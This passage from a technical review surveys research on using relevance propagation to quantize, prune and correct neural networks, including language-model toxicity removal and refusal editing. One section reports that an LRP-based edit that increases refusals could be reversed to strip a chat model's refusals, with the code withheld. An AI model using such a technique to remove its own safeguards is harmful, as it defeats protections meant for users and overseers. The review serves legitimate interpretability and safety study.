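ECQx uses the same number of bits throughout the network, but other researchers have used relevance to give more bits to the parts that seem more important. *Compressing Deep Neural Networks Using Explainable AI* (Soroush, Raji and Ghavami, 2025) pruned a small network on a toy dataset, then gave 16 bits to the more relevant half of each layer and 8 bits to the rest. The resulting network had 90.5% accuracy at 1.2 megabytes. Uniform quantization gave 90.1% at 0.82 megabytes and 90.8% at 1.65, so the mixed network did about as well as one would expect for its size. These results are therefore little evidence that assigning the extra bits by relevance helped.

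Two papers from the Rochester Institute of Technology tested the idea on vision transformers and ImageNet. Ranjan and Savakis (2024), in *LRP-QViT*, combined relevance with gradients to score each layer, averaged the scores over 50,000 images, and used them to assign bits without retraining. Their follow-up, Ranjan and Savakis (2025), in *Mix-QViT*, added a sensitivity score, which measures how the loss changes when one type of layer gets more or fewer bits. It then chooses the bit widths that maximise

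Σ (importance × bits − sensitivity × bits)

within a fixed model size and amount of computation. The table shows ImageNet accuracy at an average of 4 bits. Both methods build on an existing one, RepQ-ViT, and first improve it by clipping extreme values in its quantization settings, which has nothing to do with relevance.

| Network | Full precision | RepQ-ViT | With clipping | LRP-QViT | Mix-QViT |
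|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 81.4% | 65.1% | 68.3% | 70.8% | 72.3% |
| ViT-B | 84.5% | 68.5% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 76.4% |
| DeiT-S | 79.9% | 69.0% | 70.8% | 72.4% | 74.4% |
| Swin-S | 83.2% | 79.5% | 80.6% | 81.4% | 81.1% |

Clipping accounts for more than half of LRP-QViT's improvement over RepQ-ViT on all four networks. The rest comes from varying the number of bits per layer, which is only partly based on relevance. A fixed rule gives 5 bits to every layer in the first two blocks of the transformer, and relevance determines which later layers get fewer bits to compensate. On DeiT-S, the extra bits alone raised accuracy from 70.8% to 75.7%, and the cuts lowered it to 72.8%. Ranjan and Savakis did not compare these cuts with random ones, so it is unclear how much relevance helped.

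The follow-up also tested relevance alone. Without the sensitivity score, DeiT-S reached only 1.5% accuracy, compared with 70.8% when every layer had 4 bits. The formula had given 6 bits to the layers with high relevance and only 2 to some of the others, too few for them to work. Sensitivity alone did even worse, at 0.4%, but this was hardly a fair test, since the formula then contained only penalties. A layer's relevance describes its contribution at full precision, and a layer that contributes little can still reduce accuracy a lot when its values are badly rounded.

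Choosing bit widths by relevance alone did work when the network was retrained. With 1, 2 or 3 bits per layer and an average of 2, it raised DeiT-S's accuracy from 68.0% to 73.9% with one training method and from 75.7% to 76.4% with another. Retraining can compensate for a poor allocation, and the narrower range of bit widths also ruled out the most extreme allocations.

Ranjan and Savakis also measured speed on an NVIDIA 3090 graphics card. DeiT-S processed 552 images per second at full precision and 437 in the 4-bit version from the table, while Swin-S dropped from 511 to 245. The card probably spent extra time converting between formats instead of calculating directly with 4-bit numbers.

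### Do quantized networks keep the same explanations?

A quantized network can match the original's accuracy while relying on different parts of the image. In the KAIST workshop paper *Understanding the Impact of Quantization on Model Explainability*, Chung, Kim and Choi (2025) quantized three image classifiers to 4 bits, one layer at a time. They compared heatmaps from before and after quantization on 500 ImageNet images, using LRP, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, which highlights regions using the last convolutional layer.

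The heatmaps changed more as more layers lost precision. Errors in early layers affected them most, although activations changed more in later layers. Chung and colleagues therefore recommend keeping early layers at higher precision, as LRP-QViT does to preserve accuracy. LRP's heatmaps changed least among the three methods. This may make LRP convenient for quantized models, but a method's heatmaps can also be stable because it is insensitive to real changes in the network.

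Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, found that the drift in heatmaps depends heavily on the type of network. They compared five image classifiers at 8 and 4 bits, using Grad-CAM and LIME, which hides parts of an image and measures how the prediction changes. DenseNet-161's LIME heatmaps had a correlation of 0.98 with the originals even at 4 bits. For EfficientNet-B0, the correlation was only 0.23 at 8 bits and 0.11 at 4. Some of the drift may be noise, because LIME hides parts at random and the paper does not report how much two runs on the same network differ.

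The new heatmaps described the quantized networks about as well as the old ones had described the originals. Rabbi and colleagues tested this by removing or restoring the highlighted regions and measuring the network's confidence. For most networks, the scores changed little after quantization. A low correlation between the old and new heatmaps may therefore mean that the network has changed rather than that the new explanation is wrong. On images that only the quantized network got wrong, the Grad-CAM heatmaps before and after quantization were negatively correlated on average, so the errors came with a shift to other parts of the image. The tests covered only two tasks, pizza against steak and bikes against bicycles, and did not include LRP.

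*Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined the explanations that language models write for their own outputs. Quantization often made these explanations worse, but the effect depended on the model and the technique, and some quantized models produced better explanations than their full-precision versions. None of the three studies tested networks quantized using relevance, so it is not known whether ECQx preserves explanations better than ordinary quantization.

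## Compressing and correcting language models

Compression is meant to preserve a network's behaviour, but researchers have also used LRP to change it, by finding and removing something the network has learned wrongly. This work began with image classifiers and the Clever Hans effect, in which a model gets right answers by relying on an irrelevant cue in its training data. The effect is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

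*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber et al., 2022) groups similar heatmaps from many images of a class. If relevance falls on a watermark throughout one group, the network probably uses the watermark to recognise the class. The paper describes two ways to correct this. The first adds the cue to images of other classes and fine-tunes the network, so that the cue no longer points to one class. The second finds the direction in a layer's activations that represents the cue and removes it without retraining.

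Both remedies require someone to notice the cue. *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, 2023) deals with cues that nobody has noticed, perhaps because they are missing from the images a user checked. Its method, explanation-guided exposure minimization, preserves what the network does on images whose explanations the user has approved, and weakens the parts that are inactive on those images. If no approved image has a watermark, for example, the method weakens the parts that detect watermarks. In tests on photographs, the corrected networks relied much less on hidden cues and classified new images more accurately. But the approved images need to be varied, because the method can also weaken useful features that none of them contains.

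### One procedure for three purposes

Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) used LRP to compress and correct language models in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*. Most of the team had also worked on the 2024 retest of pruning rules. The experiments described here come from the first version of the paper, dated June 2025. A later version is titled *Attribution-guided Pruning for Insight and Control*, and its title omits compression and limits the subject to "small-scale" models.

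A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by scoring every possible next token. LRP passes relevance back from these scores using the epsilon rule and a set of rules called AttnLRP, which handle the softmax in attention heads. As in ECQx, a weight's relevance is the message that passes through it. Hatefi and colleagues do not fine-tune the model. The choice of reference samples determines what the pruning achieves.

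| Purpose | Reference samples | Parts removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | Ordinary text | Those that matter least for ordinary text |
| Finding a circuit | Examples of one task | Those that matter least for the task |
| Correction | Ordinary text, and prompts that trigger an unwanted behaviour | Those that matter more for the unwanted behaviour than for ordinary text |

### Compression compared with Wanda

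For compression, the main competitor was Wanda, which Sun, Liu and colleagues introduced in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023). It multiplies the size of each weight by the size of the activations that reach it:

score = |w_ij| · ‖a_i‖

Here ‖a_i‖ is the square root of the sum of squared activations of neuron i over all tokens in the reference samples. Wanda needs only a forward pass. It compares each weight with the others that feed the same neuron, which form one row of the weight matrix, and removes the same fraction of weights from every row.

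Hatefi and colleagues also applied LRP row by row, using 128 passages of 2,048 tokens from C4, a collection of web text. The table shows the results with half the weights in the linear layers set to zero. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 equals the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Accuracy is the average over seven language tasks.

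| Method | TinyLlama, perplexity | Accuracy | Llama-2-7B, perplexity | Accuracy | Llama-3-8B, perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 7.98 | 48.7% | 5.48 | 59.7% | 6.13 | 63.9% |
| Weight magnitude | 24.42 | 41.4% | 16.13 | 51.3% | 206.82 | 38.8% |
| Wanda | 11.52 | 45.5% | 6.94 | 55.9% | 9.86 | 57.1% |
| LRP | 11.85 | 44.7% | 7.14 | 54.7% | 9.82 | 55.2% |

LRP and Wanda both did far better than weight magnitude. Wanda was slightly ahead of LRP, with higher accuracy in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and task.

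The formulas explain why the two methods are so close. For a single token, and ignoring the small constant ε, the relevance of a weight is

R_w = a_i · w_ij · (R_j / z_j)

All the weights in a row feed the same neuron j, so they share the factor R_j / z_j. Ranking them by the size of their relevance gives the same order as ranking them by |a_i · w_ij|, which is Wanda's score for one token. The methods differ only in how they combine tokens. Wanda adds up squares, which cannot cancel. LRP gives more weight to tokens for which neuron j affects the prediction, but a weight's relevance may be positive for one token and negative for the next, so the average probably needs more text to stabilize.

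The experiments fit this account. Wanda's scores were stable even with a single passage, while LRP did poorly with few passages and kept improving as the number grew. With 8,192 passages, LRP's perplexity on TinyLlama fell to 11.35, below Wanda's 11.52 with 128. LRP takes about five seconds per passage and Wanda about one, so this small improvement took more than 11 hours of computation instead of about two minutes. LRP also needed about 60 gigabytes of memory for a single passage, while Wanda needed about 5. Wanda's official code ran out of memory above 1,024 passages, so the experiments don't compare the two methods at 8,192.

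Hatefi and colleagues conclude that Wanda is better for compression with few reference samples, while LRP is better at finding the parts that matter for a specific task because it concentrates its scores on fewer weights.

Comparing weights within a row also discards LRP's extra information about how much neuron j itself matters. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested a setting where this information matters by removing whole rows, ranked across the entire model, from five language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. With 30% of rows removed, Llama-3.1-8B had a perplexity of 830 when rows were ranked by LRP, 98 by integrated gradients, and about 360,000 by a version of Wanda that adds up the scores in each row.

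LRP did far better than Wanda, but a model with a perplexity of 830 is useless. LRP also seems to have selected rows poorly within each layer. When Eswar and colleagues removed as many rows from each layer as LRP had, but picked them at random, perplexity was only 459. LRP's advantage on this model therefore came from how it spread the deletions across layers. Its selection within layers might have been better with more text, since the reference samples were only 128 passages of at most 128 tokens each.

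### Finding circuits

Hatefi and colleagues looked for a circuit using indirect object identification, a standard test. In a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom left the shop, Tom gave the keys to", the model should continue with "Anna". They drew six sets of 128 such sentences and scored the parts of the 125-million-parameter OPT language model. They then removed the lowest-ranked parts while tracking accuracy. If a method ranks the parts well, accuracy stays high until only a small circuit remains.

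Selecting individual weights with LRP or Wanda gave much smaller circuits than selecting them with gradients or activations, and LRP gave the smallest. These weights were in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately between the attention layers. Wanda worked best when weights were compared within rows, and LRP when they were compared across the whole model, which fits the idea that LRP's advantage comes from the factor R_j / z_j.

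No method could remove many attention heads without damaging performance on the task, and Wanda cannot score whole heads. Hatefi and colleagues infer that OPT needs all its heads working together. However, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced the same task to 26 of the 144 heads in another small model, GPT-2. Wang and colleagues replaced the other heads' output with its average instead of zero, which disturbs the model less and may explain some of the difference.

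Later work found circuits more effectively by training the scores. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) starts with equal scores for all parts of the model and picks a random circuit size at each training step. The parts outside the circuit receive activations from a contrasting input, such as the same sentence with different names, and training adjusts the scores so that the model still gives the original answer. On a benchmark with four language models and tasks including indirect objects, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, this method beat every other method tested, including AttnLRP. It trains the scores directly for what the benchmark measures, whereas LRP calculates them without removing any parts.

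### Removing toxic and repetitive outputs

For correction, Hatefi and colleagues compute the average relevance of each part twice and subtract:

R_diff = mean R(general text) − mean R(unwanted outputs)

They remove the parts with the lowest difference first. Suppose neuron A has a relevance of 0.02 on general text and 0.10 on toxic outputs, while neuron B has 0.30 and 0.32. Subtracting toxic relevance from general relevance gives −0.08 for A and −0.02 for B, so they remove A first. B matters more for toxic outputs, but the model also needs it for ordinary text. Subtraction does not always protect neurons like B. If B's toxic relevance were 0.45, its difference would be −0.15 and they would remove it before A, although it matters 15 times as much for ordinary text.

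For the toxicity test, the researchers collected 93 prompts to which OPT gave replies that scored at least 0.9 on Perspective API, an automatic service that rates toxicity from 0 to 1. They used 128 samples from C4 as the general text. Removing 100 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, from the first layer of the feed-forward blocks lowered average toxicity, in the best case without raising perplexity. The effect varied from prompt to prompt, and the paper shows the size of the average reduction only in a graph.

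Hatefi and colleagues graph results for the same 93 prompts they used to select the neurons, and they mention no held-out prompts. Since they had picked prompts with extremely toxic replies, almost any disturbance to the model would probably have lowered the average toxicity. Removing neurons chosen by Wanda or gradients reduced toxicity less, which is a partial check, but removing random neurons would have been a clearer one.

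The repetition test used 53 prompts written by ChatGPT. Fewer than half the tokens in OPT's replies were distinct. Removing about 7,000 weights, or 0.03% of those in the same layers, made the replies more varied with little effect on perplexity. The paper again reports the change only in graphs and measures it on the same prompts used to select the weights. Some of the prompts are instructions to repeat, such as "Repeat this forever:", so a more varied reply is not necessarily better. Repetition is also common when a model always picks the most likely next token, and changing that setting may be a simpler remedy than pruning.

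Hatefi and colleagues acknowledge that the best layers to prune, and whether to prune neurons or single weights, depend on the behaviour. Correction also depends on finding prompts that isolate the behaviour from the model's general abilities. They warn that someone could use the same technique to amplify harmful behaviour.

### Correction tested on new prompts

Eswar and colleagues provide better evidence that correction with LRP can carry over to new prompts. They made chat models refuse more harmful requests by removing rows that favoured compliance. They propagated relevance from the difference between the scores of tokens that open a refusal, such as "Unfortunately", and tokens that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure". They then compared relevance on 64 harmful prompts with relevance on matched harmless ones. They also penalised removing rows that matter for ordinary text, which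 addresses the weakness of plain subtraction.

The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B refused harmful prompts that were not used to score the rows. The control removed the same number of random rows from each layer.

| Type of request | Rows removed | Refusals, rows chosen by LRP | Refusals, random rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81% | 27% |
| Crime | 2% | 93% | 26% |
| Adult content | 1% | 50% | 4% |
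| Medical | 10% | 77% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 10% | 56% | 0.5% |

Before the edits, the model refused 49% of the hate prompts and 2% of the legal ones. The LRP figures are for the best of 36 settings, which probably inflates them, but the gap between them and the random rows is too large for that to be the main explanation.

The edits had serious side effects. After the hate and crime edits, the model refused between 57% and 88% of harmless requests that merely look harmful, up from 30%. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, also fell by 22 to 34 percentage points, even though perplexity rose by only 2 to 4. After the medical and legal edits, it solved none of the maths problems. Hatefi and colleagues measured general ability after correction only by perplexity, so they could have missed such damage.

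Integrated gradients also worked, and did better than LRP in nine of ten cases on the two smallest models. The top 1% of rows chosen by each method overlapped by only 3 to 6%, yet removing either set increased refusals. A set of parts that LRP identifies may therefore be one of many whose removal would have a similar effect, and is weak evidence of how the model normally produces the behaviour. Eswar and colleagues note that reversing the signs in their method could remove refusals, and they withhold the code for doing so.

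### Pruning models that reason

Two other papers from 2026 examined how to prune a model without losing its ability to solve problems in several steps. Neither tested LRP.

*Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (Sheth, Lin and colleagues, June 2026) scored each attention head by switching it off and measuring how much the loss rose on reasoning problems. The method multiplied the size of each weight by its head's importance, scaled from 1 to 10, and removed the weights with the lowest products. Weights in feed-forward layers received the average importance of the heads in the same layer.

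Sheth and colleagues compared this method only with Wanda. At 20% sparsity, Llama-3-8B answered 70.8% of a set of science questions correctly with the new method and 43.9% with Wanda, but the new method did worse on GSM8K, at 65.4% against 72.1%. The results look noisy, since Wanda's GSM8K score was lower at 10% sparsity (59.5%) than at 20%. At 50% sparsity, the new method raised perplexity to 428, compared with 56 for Wanda. They attribute this to their crude scores for the feed-forward layers.

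They describe Hatefi's method as based on integrated gradients, but it uses LRP. Their results also do not show whether switching heads off works better than LRP. Their finding about reference samples is more likely to apply to Hatefi's method. Scoring heads on encyclopedia text instead of reasoning problems tended to lower accuracy on maths and science questions. The web text in Hatefi's compression tests may likewise be a poor choice for a model that has to reason.

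In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) examined four models that write out their reasoning before answering. Mishra scored each head by the effect of replacing its output with its average, and scored neurons partly with attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of such replacements. These models have usually stated the answer in their reasoning before they give it as the final answer, so the loss on the final answer is almost zero and removing a head barely changes that loss. Pruning heads by their effect on the answer instead of the reasoning lowered GSM8K accuracy by 28 and 32 percentage points on the two smaller models. The results for the two larger models were inconclusive.

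LRP would avoid part of this problem because it starts from a token's score instead of the loss. But relevance traced back from the final answer would probably still be higher for parts that copy the answer from the preceding text than for parts that computed it.

Scores for single neurons were close to random. Rankings computed separately on two halves of the reference samples had a correlation of 0.06 for single neurons, compared with 0.78 for groups of 100 neurons. In 90% of the groups, removing all 100 neurons together had the opposite effect to the sum of their individual effects.

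LRP may be more repeatable than this. In Eswar's tests, its rankings of rows from 8 and 128 samples had a correlation of 0.91, although the larger set included the smaller one. But repeatable scores can still be wrong. Rankings by average activation had a correlation of 0.99 and led to the removal of rows that the model needed. LRP's scores for single neurons also can't be used to predict the combined effect of deleting 100 neurons, but Hatefi's toxicity test measured that effect directly by removing all 100 together.

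Mishra also tried to isolate neurons specific to reasoning by subtracting their importance on other text, much as Hatefi and colleagues did for toxicity. Removing the top 1% of these neurons raised the loss on reasoning by 0.42, while removing the top 1% ranked without the subtraction raised it by 0.70. Protecting the generally important neurons should therefore preserve reasoning better. For correction, a smaller effect on the target behaviour may be acceptable if it does less damage to the rest of the model, but this comparison did not measure that damage. Eswar's results show that subtraction with LRP can identify rows that affect refusal. Reasoning may be harder to isolate because it draws on more of the network.
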